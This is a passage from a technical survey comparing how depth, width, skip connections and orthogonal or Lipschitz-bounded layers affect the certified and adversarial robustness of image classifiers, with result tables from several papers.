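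The table shows the best result for each network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In DenseNet-100, skip connections carry the outputs of earlier layers directly to many later ones.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny, 12 layers | 18 million | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18, four skip connections | 15 million | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 15 million | 32.3% | 22.3% |
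| ResNet-34 | 25 million | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 36.4% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-Large | 66 million | 38.1% | 3.0% |

These networks were about ten times larger than earlier provably trained ones, but they did not set a record for certified accuracy. Plain convolutional networks trained with IBP had already reached about 29% at this radius, according to results that Xu and colleagues collected.

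The deeper networks were hard to train. With a standard IBP schedule, SkipNet-18 reached only 10.2% clean accuracy, no better than guessing. Mirman and colleagues succeeded by training on boxes that started as single points inside the permitted region and gradually grew to fill it. For some networks they also added "abstract layers", which leave the network's output unchanged but make the bounds account for some of the dependence between neurons. With one training scheme, these layers raised ResNet-Tiny's certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6%.

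Networks with many skip connections needed abstract layers less. Mirman and colleagues suggest that such a network can first learn a small, provable classifier along its shortest paths, then use the remaining layers only where they loosen the bounds little. This fits the calculation above, in which bounds stay tight as long as each F varies little within the box. ResNet-Large, whose shortest path is the longest of the six networks, had by far the lowest certified accuracy. However, they stopped training it after 100 epochs because it took too much compute, while they trained ResNet-Tiny and SkipNet-18 for 350 or 400 epochs in most comparisons.

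The closest to a controlled test of skip connections is the comparison between SkipNet-18 and ResNet-18. They have the same depth and about the same numbers of neurons and parameters, but ResNet-18 has more skip connections. ResNet-18's certified accuracy was 1.1 points higher and its clean accuracy 3.9 points higher. The training schemes also differed, and only SkipNet-18 had a penalty on large weights, so the skip connections may not explain the higher accuracy.

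Two later studies compared residual networks with versions of CNN7, which has no skip connections. Xu and colleagues trained with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion. Shi and colleagues trained with IBP, using their own initialization, batch normalization, and extra loss terms early in training that kept the bounds tight and the ReLUs balanced. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet.

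| Network | CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues | TinyImageNet, Xu and colleagues | TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 33.38 | 34.42 | 12.69 | 17.55 |
| Wide residual network | 32.23 | 34.09 | 15.86 | 17.51 |
| ResNeXt | 31.75 | 33.09 | 13.05 | 14.23 |
| DenseNet | 32.43 | – | 14.56 | – |

On CIFAR-10, CNN7 came first in both studies. In Shi and colleagues' study, it led the wide residual network by only 0.33 points, about as much as the standard deviation between runs. With a shorter schedule of 70 epochs, the wide residual network led by 0.1 points. CNN7's lead was clearer on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, where it reached 88.97%, compared with 88.24% for the wide residual network and 86.57% for ResNeXt. The standard deviations there were at most 0.17 points.

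Residual networks had their best result on TinyImageNet. In Xu and colleagues' study, the wide residual network beat CNN7 by 3.2 points in certified accuracy and 6.2 points in clean accuracy. A year later, in Shi and colleagues' study, the two were level. Shi and colleagues had made their wide residual network five times smaller to save time, which may be why it lost its lead. But CNN7's certified accuracy had also risen by almost five points, and it kept most of that gain, reaching 17.08%, when they trained it with plain IBP, without the new initialization and loss terms. Other details of the training setup therefore made a larger difference than the choice between a plain and a residual network.

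These comparisons show that residual networks can be trained with interval bounds to roughly the same certified accuracy as plain ones. They don't isolate the effect of the skip connection, because the networks also differ in width, depth and type of convolution.

Skip connections have not become common in IBP-based training since then. CTBENCH in 2024 and Kaulen and colleagues in 2026 still used CNN7 and its variants. A residual network might do better if it were tuned as thoroughly as CNN7 has been, but the published results give little reason to expect a large gain.

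### Chains and residual networks under attack

Skip connections could make a network more resistant to attacks even if they don't improve its certified accuracy. But they also make training easier, and a better-trained network usually classifies more unmodified images correctly, which can itself raise robust accuracy. Suppose a network without skip connections has 60% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy, and a residual network has 80% and 40%. The attack succeeds on half of the correctly classified images in both cases, so the residual network's ten-point lead in robust accuracy comes from its higher clean accuracy.

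*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) compared residual networks with chains, which are the same networks without skip connections and have the same number of parameters. The networks were small. Their three groups of layers had 4, 8 and 16 channels, or 8, 16 and 32 in a wider version. At depth n, each group had n units of two convolutions, so a network of depth 4 had 24 convolutions across its three groups.

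In the narrower version, the residual networks were consistently more robust than the chains on CIFAR-10. In the wider version, the chains were more robust at depths 3 and 4. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute the chains' advantage to the residual networks reaching zero training loss very quickly, so that their weights stopped changing during the phase of training when robustness usually improved most. This explanation fits poorly with a training curve from the same paper, which shows an ordinary feed-forward network becoming less robust as training continued.

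Cazenavette and colleagues trained these networks with the ordinary loss on unmodified images and presented their approach as an alternative to adversarial training. They tested the networks against only one weak attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel once, by the full radius, in the direction that raises the loss. Networks without robust training usually have almost no robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so their ranking under FGSM is weak evidence of which would resist a strong attack.

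Cazenavette and colleagues report that the deeper chains were also hard to train at both widths. Some of the residual networks' advantage at large depths must therefore come from easier optimisation. At smaller depths, where the chains trained well, the wider residual networks did better than the wider chains in some cases and worse in others.

Cazenavette and colleagues offer a reason why skip connections might improve robustness, apart from making optimisation easier. They treat a whole network as an approximate solution to one large sparse coding problem, which means describing the input with as few active features as possible. Such a description is less sensitive to noise if the features overlap little. Skip connections lower the minimum overlap that the architecture allows, so a less sensitive network is possible, but training is not guaranteed to find one.

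### Residual blocks under adversarial training

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* because they trained all their networks adversarially. Most of their experiments used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions on an image and on its perturbed version. They trained with PGD-10 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and tested with PGD-20 and CW-40, a 40-step attack with a different loss. Their networks were between WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 in size.

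Huang and colleagues removed the skip connection from the basic block, which has two 3 by 3 convolutions. They show the results only as curves, so the figures here are estimates read from the graph. Robust accuracy without skip connections ranged from about 38% to 55% across network sizes, attacks and positions of the ReLU, compared with about 53% to 57% for ordinary wide residual networks of the same sizes. The best networks without skip connections came close to the residual networks, but some lost about 15 points, which looks more like a failure of training than a specific weakness to attacks.

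Clean accuracy can't fully distinguish whether skip connections make optimisation easier or help robustness carry over to new images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images, so easier optimisation can raise robust accuracy without raising clean accuracy. Comparing robust accuracy on the training images would be a better test. If a network without skip connections did worse than a residual network on those images, its problem would be optimisation. If it matched the residual network there and did worse only on test images, skip connections would be helping robustness carry over.

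The position of the ReLU also affects the skip path. In a post-activation block, a ReLU follows the addition, so the skip path passes through a ReLU that sets negative values to zero. In a pre-activation block, normalisation and ReLU come before each convolution, and the skip path consists only of additions. Moving the ReLU to the front substantially improved the robust accuracy of the basic block.

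Pre-activation made little difference for two other designs. The bottleneck block has a 3 by 3 convolution between two 1 by 1 convolutions, which change the number of channels. The inverted bottleneck is instead widest in the middle. Pre-activation helped the bottleneck slightly in large networks and the inverted bottleneck slightly in small ones. The clean skip path therefore matters more in some blocks than in others. With pre-activation, basic blocks were better in small networks and bottleneck blocks were better in large ones.

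Another experiment added a skip connection inside the block. Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) is a small module that averages each channel over the whole feature map, uses these averages to compute a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies the channel by its factor. SE usually improves ordinary image classifiers. Huang and colleagues tried it in several positions in a large bottleneck network.

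| Position of the SE module | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| After the convolutions (standard) | 84.56% | 56.87% | 54.52% |
| Directly after the 3 by 3 convolution | 85.26% | 57.10% | 54.77% |
| On the skip path | 85.20% | 57.04% | 54.94% |
| Before the convolutions | 85.81% | 57.31% | 55.32% |
| After the convolutions, with an extra skip | 85.75% | 57.86% | 55.95% |

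Placing the module in the standard position lowered all three accuracies. But with or without the module, 67.3% of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly under PGD, so robust accuracy fell in proportion to clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues write that every existing variant reduces robustness, although placing the module before the convolutions raised accuracy under CW by 0.25 points.

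They suspected that SE suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly, so they added a skip connection around the module. SE multiplies each channel z by a factor g between 0 and 1. With the extra skip, the output is z + gz = (1 + g)z, so the multiplier lies between 1 and 2. The module can no longer switch a channel off, and it can strengthen one channel relative to another by at most a factor of two. Compared with no SE module, this raised robust accuracy by 0.37 points under PGD and 0.88 under CW. The PGD gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 points for the network without SE.

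Huang and colleagues then combined the changes in a network with 11 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16. All versions had 262 to 270 million parameters and needed almost the same computation. Aggregated convolutions split the channels into parallel groups, and hierarchical convolutions also connect these groups in sequence. The last column is the PGD-20 accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

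| Block, all with pre-activation | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-40 | Share surviving PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% | 66.4% |
| Bottleneck | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% | 67.3% |
| + aggregated convolution | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% | 67.3% |
| + hierarchical convolution | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% | 68.9% |
| + SE with extra skip | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% | 69.9% |

Robust accuracy under PGD rose by 3.7 points from the first row to the last, while clean accuracy rose by only one point, so higher clean accuracy explains only a small part of the gain. The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10, almost two points, came from hierarchical convolutions. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PGD accuracy rose from 29.76% to 33.88%.

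Other changes within the block rarely helped. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch, changed accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by more than three on TinyImageNet. Larger kernels had no general benefit on CIFAR-10. Smooth alternatives to ReLU mostly didn't help with the standard 100-epoch training, although SiLU did better than ReLU with a longer schedule that also averaged the weights over time.

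Every network in the last table has a skip connection around each block, so the 3.7-point difference measures the effect of improving the residual block, not of adding skip connections. Huang and colleagues gained further robustness by redistributing depth and width between the stages.

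## Depth in networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Some provably robust networks are certified using their Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. These networks have grown to 32 layers and more, while researchers who train with interval bounds still mostly use a seven-layer network.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant L gives "cat" a score of 1.9 and the runner-up, "dog", a score of 1.5. The margin M is 0.4. An attacker changes the picture by δ, whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. The list of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖, also in Euclidean length. The margin shrinks fastest if "cat" falls and "dog" rises by the same amount a. The scores have then moved by √2·a and the margin has shrunk by 2a, which is √2 times the movement.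 The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖, and the label cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L).

The certified radius in the example is 0.283 with L = 1, just above 72/255, and 0.028 with L = 10. Once L is known, a single forward pass gives the certified radius for any image.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

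Certified accuracies for Euclidean radii cannot be compared directly with those for per-pixel radii. The usual Euclidean radii on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A radius of 36/255 lets the attacker change one of an image's 3,072 numbers by 36 brightness steps, or all of them by 0.65 steps each. A per-pixel radius of 2/255 lets the attacker change every number by two steps, which is a Euclidean distance of 111/255, but no number by more than two, so each radius allows some images that the other does not.

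### How the layer constants multiply

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers use an upper bound, the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can scale a vector's length, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

Depth affects the bound through this product. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.1 allow a total factor of 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, which would cut the radius in the example from 0.283 to 0.042. If the constants are exactly 1, the layers allow no magnification, and if they are below 1, the limit shrinks with depth. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this to build deep convolutional networks that are robust by construction in the per-pixel norm. If each block shrinks changes to at most 0.9 times their size, 50 blocks leave at most 0.5% of the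 original change. However, such a network also hardly responds to the picture. This is acceptable in test problems for verifiers, where the correct class can be given a fixed lead by hand, but a useful classifier has to respond differently to pictures of different classes.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can also be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million. The product overestimates the true constant whenever the directions one layer stretches most are not the ones the next layer stretches most.

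Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect their input, so every vector keeps its length and the product is exactly 1 for any number of layers. A ReLU between these layers can shorten vectors because it sets negative values to zero, which often makes the true constant smaller than the computed one. Most of these networks therefore use MinMax, which takes the neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value and then the smaller.

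### Three ways to build orthogonal layers

An ordinary gradient step does not preserve orthogonality. Brau and colleagues divide the remedies into three groups. The oldest adds a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix, which brings the weights close to orthogonality but does not guarantee exact orthogonality. The second computes the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, training could adjust an angle and the layer would rotate its input by that angle. The third changes the training algorithm so that each step keeps the weights orthogonal.

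Three designs from the second group were the main competitors in 2023. BCOP assembles a convolution from small orthogonal matrices. Cayley layers use the formula (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A is a matrix that changes sign when transposed, and apply it to convolutions through a Fourier transform. SOC takes the matrix exponential of such an A and approximates it with several terms of a series, each of which requires another convolution. All three need a lot of memory or computation.

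GloRo (2021) needs less computation because it doesn't force each layer's Lipschitz constant to be 1. During training, it computes the product of these constants and adds an artificial class to the output. This class's score is the highest that any competing class could reach within the radius. If the correct class still scores highest, the image is certified. Ordinary classification training with this extra class therefore encourages large margins and small constants.

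### Why ordinary residual blocks get a loose bound

The Lipschitz constant of a residual block x + g(x) is usually bounded by 1 + Lip(g), where Lip(g) is the Lipschitz constant of the residual branch. The block reaches this bound only when a change in the input changes g's output in the same direction. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that this rarely happens, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

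Suppose the function g in a residual block x + g(x) rotates its input by 90 degrees and halves its length. By Pythagoras' theorem, the block multiplies lengths by √1.25, or about 1.12, but the standard bound adds the Lipschitz constants of the two terms and gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Over twelve such blocks, the true factor is about 3.8 and the bound is about 130, so the certified radius would be about 34 times smaller than the true factor allows. Interval bounds also lose precision at the addition because they bound x and g(x) separately.

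Each block in Hu and colleagues' network, LiResNet, has a single convolution and no nonlinear function. The block computes x + Conv(x), which is equivalent to one convolution with 1 added at the centre of the kernel for each channel's connection to itself. Hu and colleagues compute the Lipschitz constant of this merged convolution, so the skip connection adds no error to the bound. A MinMax activation after each block makes the network nonlinear.

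The merged block can represent exactly the same functions as a plain convolution, so the skip connection helps only by making training easier.

A nonlinear residual block can also have a constant of 1, as the convex potential layer in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) does. The layer subtracts a branch that uses the same weights before and after the ReLU. In one dimension, with a weight of 1, it computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has a constant of 1, whereas the standard bound would be 1 + 2 = 3. Meunier and colleagues note that their layers may shrink changes by more than the certificate assumes, which would make the certified radii smaller than necessary. Their largest network, with 236 million parameters, has a certified accuracy of 64.4% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, compared with 66.9% for a LiResNet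 with 49 million parameters.

### LiResNet at different depths

Hu and colleagues trained three kinds of network with GloRo, all with 256 channels and the same loss. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

| Dataset | Network | 6 blocks | 12 blocks | 18 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain convolutional | 64.0 | 59.2 | did not converge |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary residual | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
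| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 65.5 | 66.3 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain convolutional | 36.5 | 35.0 | did not converge |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary residual | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 37.2 | 37.8 | 38.0 |

The plain network got worse with depth. Its bound is computed the same way as LiResNet's and its layers can represent the same functions, so the decline must come from training. The ordinary residual network trained at every depth but stayed about four to six points behind LiResNet. Its loose bound is a likely reason, though its blocks also differ from LiResNet's because they have two convolutions with a nonlinear function between them.

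Hu and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 against the number of layers for LiResNet, BCOP, Cayley and SOC networks. LiResNet's accuracy rose from 37.2% with six blocks (about ten layers in total) to 38.4% with 30 blocks, and was 38.3% with 36. The other three lost accuracy beyond some depth, and their best results were 31.7% for BCOP, 31.9% for Cayley and 34.8% for SOC. Hu and colleagues took these figures from the best configurations in earlier papers, so the networks differ in size and training as well as layer type.

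Adding depth to LiResNet improves certified accuracy slightly. Going from 6 to 36 blocks added 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on TinyImageNet. Training details mattered more than depth. In *Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the LiResNet paper, the 18-block network had a certified accuracy of 36.0% on CIFAR-100. The figure was two points higher in the final version, after Hu and colleagues changed the image augmentation, the optimiser and the loss.

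Widening the network helped about as much as deepening it. With 12 blocks, going from 64 to 512 channels raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 36.5% to 38.3%. The 512-channel network has about 28 million weights in its blocks, assuming 3 by 3 kernels, and the network with 36 blocks of 256 channels has about 21 million. Both reach 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100, so at this size it made no difference whether the weights went into depth or width.

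The larger advance was on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually processed at 224 by 224 pixels. BCOP, Cayley and SOC did not easily fit into memory at this size. In the first version, a LiResNet with 18 blocks of 588 channels reached 14.2% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1. In the final version, a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 86 million parameters reached 35.0% at 36/255. The smaller radius is very weak on pictures of this size, since it lets an attacker change every number by only 0.09 brightness steps. A radius of 1 allows 0.66 steps, about the same as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues describe their results as the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture and leaves a small chance of a false certificate. Certifying all 50,000 validation pictures took less than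 a minute.

### More capacity and more data

Adding convolutional blocks to LiResNet helped little beyond about a dozen blocks, and the network still could not fit all the CIFAR-10 training images. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, suspected that small errors in the layers' Lipschitz constants compound with depth and restrict the network too much. They tried other ways of adding capacity, starting from a LiResNet with 12 blocks of 512 channels. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, with each row adding to the one above. Dense layers connect every input to every output.

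| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Eight dense layers near the output | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Orthogonal weights in the layers just before them | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| Orthogonal weights and skip connections in the eight dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| More and better generated pictures | 78.1 | 50.1 |

The eight dense layers made the network both deeper and larger, and they helped far more than extra convolutional blocks had. Increasing the number of dense layers to sixteen added only another 0.3 to 0.4 points. The type of layer and the number of weights therefore mattered more than the number of layers.

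All five rows use training pictures from a diffusion model, which generates images resembling the training set. Without these pictures, the plain LiResNet reached 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100, and the final network reached 69.2% and 39.0%, so the new layers gained about two points and one point. With generated pictures, they gained 5.6 and 5.0 points, so most of the added capacity was useful only with more data. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern, in which larger models and longer training raised certified accuracy without much overfitting once generated pictures were available.

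### Block reflector layers

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced a cheaper orthogonal layer. From a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows, it computes the weights

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V is a single column, W is a mirror reflection that reverses the direction of V and leaves everything perpendicular to V unchanged. With more columns, W reverses several directions. W is orthogonal without a series or repeated approximation, which saves time and memory.

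This saving affects how deep a network can be. When Lai and colleagues tried different layer types in the same LiResNet design, they could fit 12 backbone layers of the new type or of SOC, six Cayley layers, but only two of a type called LOT. With generated images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 was 78.3% for the new layer, 78.2% for SOC, 77.7% for Cayley and 76.4% for LOT. LOT was only 1.9 points behind the new layer despite having a sixth as many backbone layers, and some of that gap may come from the layer type rather than depth.

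A separate test kept the depth at ten and doubled the basic width from 32 to 64. With block reflector layers, certified accuracy rose from 35.4% to 36.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.1% to 28.4% on TinyImageNet. LOT ran out of memory on TinyImageNet at the larger widths.

Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, reached 37.6% on ImageNet without generated pictures, compared with 35.3% for their LiResNet baseline. Of the 2.3-point gain, 1.3 points came from a new loss, 0.5 from a different pooling layer and 0.5 from the block reflector layers. The loss stops rewarding larger margins on pictures that already have a large one, so training can improve the others. Lai and colleagues argue that this matters because a small Lipschitz constant limits how many pictures can have large margins at once.

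### LipNeXt and networks with a billion parameters

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters. Each block mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and, in place of learned convolutions, shifts some channels one pixel up, down, left or right to bring in information from neighbouring positions. The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by moving along the set of orthogonal matrices, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. The nonlinear function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and, like the orthogonal matrices, preserves the length of small changes.

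The table compares ImageNet results at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The second row is the LiResNet with added dense layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 86 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet with dense layers (2023) | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
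| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The larger LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only 0.5 percentage points higher than that of the BRONet trained with generated images. Its advantage over earlier work is clearer at a Euclidean radius of 1, where its certified accuracy is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

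Both LipNeXt networks in the table have 32 blocks, so the second gets its extra parameters from width alone. Hu and colleagues tested depth and width separately on 400 ImageNet classes at a Euclidean radius of 1. In one series, they held the total at about a billion parameters:

| Depth | Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
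| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

A sixteenfold difference in depth changed certified accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and the best depth was in the middle.

The other two series varied one dimension and let the size grow. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 blocks raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%. Quadrupling the number of parameters from there gave 30.0% when done by doubling the width and 26.8% when done by going to 128 blocks. The 26.8% is doubtful because the table above lists 28.9% for the same depth and width, and the paper does not explain the difference. With either figure, adding width to the 32-block network helped more than adding depth. Up to 32 blocks, depth had helped about as much as width for the same increase in parameters.

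On CIFAR-10 without generated images, doubling the width of a 32-block network raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy rose and certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting. Adding generated images allowed a network with 512 million parameters to reach 81.7% at 36/255, compared with 79.2% for one with 256 million. In three years, the main obstacle on CIFAR-10 had changed from networks that could not fit the training images to a shortage of training images.

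*LiST* (July 2026) argues that the usual practice of fixing the Lipschitz constant at exactly 1 keeps networks from producing large margins, and instead scales the constant during training. Scaling alone doesn't change the certified radius, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten. It can still help through training, because cross-entropy depends on the size of the margin and so favors different solutions at different scales.

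### Errors in the computed constant

A Lipschitz certificate is invalid if the constant it uses is too small. LiResNet computes its constants with the power method, which repeatedly applies a layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction that the layer stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that this method approaches the true constant from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. The error compounds with depth, so if each of 20 constants is 1% too small, the radius is 22% too large.

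Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found a related fault in the published GloRo code. For a layer whose only weight was 0.00001, the code returned a constant about 6% too small. They consider the code good enough for training but recommend a formally verified program for the final certificates. Even such a program can be wrong if it assumes exact arithmetic, because computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) therefore subtracts an allowance for rounding from the margin. So far, the method covers fully connected ReLU networks, and residual connections would need an extra term.

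### Depth with balls and with boxes

For the seven random orthogonal layers of 500 neurons from the discussion of interval bounds, a Lipschitz bound is far tighter than IBP's under the same per-pixel attack. If each input changes by at most ε, the Euclidean length of the change is at most √500·ε, or about 22.4ε. Orthogonal layers preserve this length, so no output can move by more than 22.4ε, however many layers there are. The true maximum is about 17.8ε on average, while IBP's limit is about 575 million ε.

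The wrapping effect is what makes IBP's limit so loose. Rotating a ball leaves it unchanged, so a bound based on balls avoids this effect. This part of the harm from depth therefore occurs only with interval bounds, as does the loosening with width in random networks.

For some other weights, Lipschitz bounds are looser than those from interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose each of 3,072 neurons outputs the average of the same 3,072 inputs, and each input can change by at most ε. No output can then change by more than ε, and IBP computes this limit exactly. The layer's Lipschitz constant is 1, but the Euclidean length of the input change can be 55ε, so the Lipschitz bound is 55 times too large. Certified training with IBP moves networks towards weights that keep interval bounds tight, whereas orthogonal layers are suited to bounds on Euclidean distance.

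Lipschitz and interval bounds share two other problems with depth. Both bounds can compound errors from layer to layer, as the product of Lipschitz constants does in ordinary residual blocks, and deep plain networks are hard to train with either. The plain GloRo networks got worse between 6 and 12 blocks, much as IBP-trained networks did beyond seven layers. A linear skip connection solved this for GloRo, but skip connections have brought no comparable gain with interval bounds.

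Depth therefore does not harm certification in general. LiResNet improved slightly up to about 30 blocks, and LipNeXt improved clearly up to 32. Compounding errors can't fully explain why the gains then level off. LipNeXt's blocks preserve the length of small changes almost exactly, which leaves hardly any error to compound, yet adding blocks beyond 32 still helped less than adding width.

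## Depth and width under adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't compute bounds, so deep and wide networks aren't limited by bound errors that accumulate across layers. Its results depend on how well the network fits adversarial examples and how much the trained network amplifies small changes to its input. A larger network should fit better but may also amplify more, so researchers have disagreed about whether size helps.

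### Capacity and magnification

Mądry and colleagues argued for larger networks because a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes. Suppose two cats lie at the points (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) of a plane and a truck lies at (2, −0.5). A horizontal line at height 0 separates the classes. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.8, the classifier must label a whole box around each point correctly. The boxes don't overlap, but the cats' boxes reach down to −0.3 and the truck's box, which lies between them, reaches up to 0.3. No straight line separates the classes now, so the boundary has to bend around the truck's box. When Mądry and colleagues made their residual network ten times as wide, both its clean and its robust accuracy rose.

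The argument against size uses the Lipschitz constant. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, considered networks whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution. Hanxun Huang, who led this work, is not the Shihua Huang whose group compared residual blocks. If layer j has h_j neurons and its weights have standard deviation σ_j, the network's expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product over all layers of

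(√h_{j−1} + √h_j) · σ_j.

Each factor is an upper bound on the expected spectral norm of one random weight matrix. With 100 neurons per layer and σ = 0.1, the factor is 2, so ten layers allow a magnification of about a thousand. With 400 neurons per layer and the same σ, the factor is 4, and ten layers allow about a million.

However, designers rarely keep σ fixed when they widen a network. Ordinary initialization sets σ = √(2/h), which makes the factor 2√2, or about 2.8, at every width. So before training, the bound grows with depth but not with width.

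The version for convolutions is also loose. For a 3 by 3 convolution with W input and W output channels on a 32 by 32 map, it gives 62√W·σ, while a rough calculation for random kernels gives only about 6√W·σ. The theorem treats the convolution as one matrix of independent weights, even though a convolution reuses the same few weights at every position.

Training also changes the weights. Hanxun Huang and colleagues plotted weights from three blocks of an adversarially trained network to support the assumption that the weights are normally distributed. Such a plot can't show whether the weights are independent, and training makes layers depend on each other.

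Their own measurements show the difference between random and trained networks. They divided the change in a layer's output by the size of the PGD-20 perturbation to the input, then averaged this ratio over the test images. Narrowing the first of the network's three stages lowered the average inside that stage but not at the network's output. Narrowing the second stage lowered it in both places, yet clean accuracy and robustness did not improve. A smaller Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough to improve robustness, and a designer can't use the bound to choose which stage to narrow.

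### Accuracy and stability

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces a way to measure the two effects of width separately. It calls an image stable if no permitted change alters the network's label for it, whether that label is right or wrong, and robust if it is both stable and correctly labeled.

Adversarial training can give these two requirements different weights. Wu and colleagues write the loss as

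clean loss + λ × (worst-case loss − clean loss).

With λ = 1, the clean losses cancel, leaving Mądry and colleagues' method. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. TRADES has a similar λ, which multiplies its penalty on differing predictions. TRADES usually uses λ = 6, which its inventors tuned on a small network.

The table shows WRN-34 networks of three widths, trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and attacked with PGD-20 at 8/255. The last three rows use the best of six values of λ for each width.

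| Widening factor | λ | Clean | Stable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
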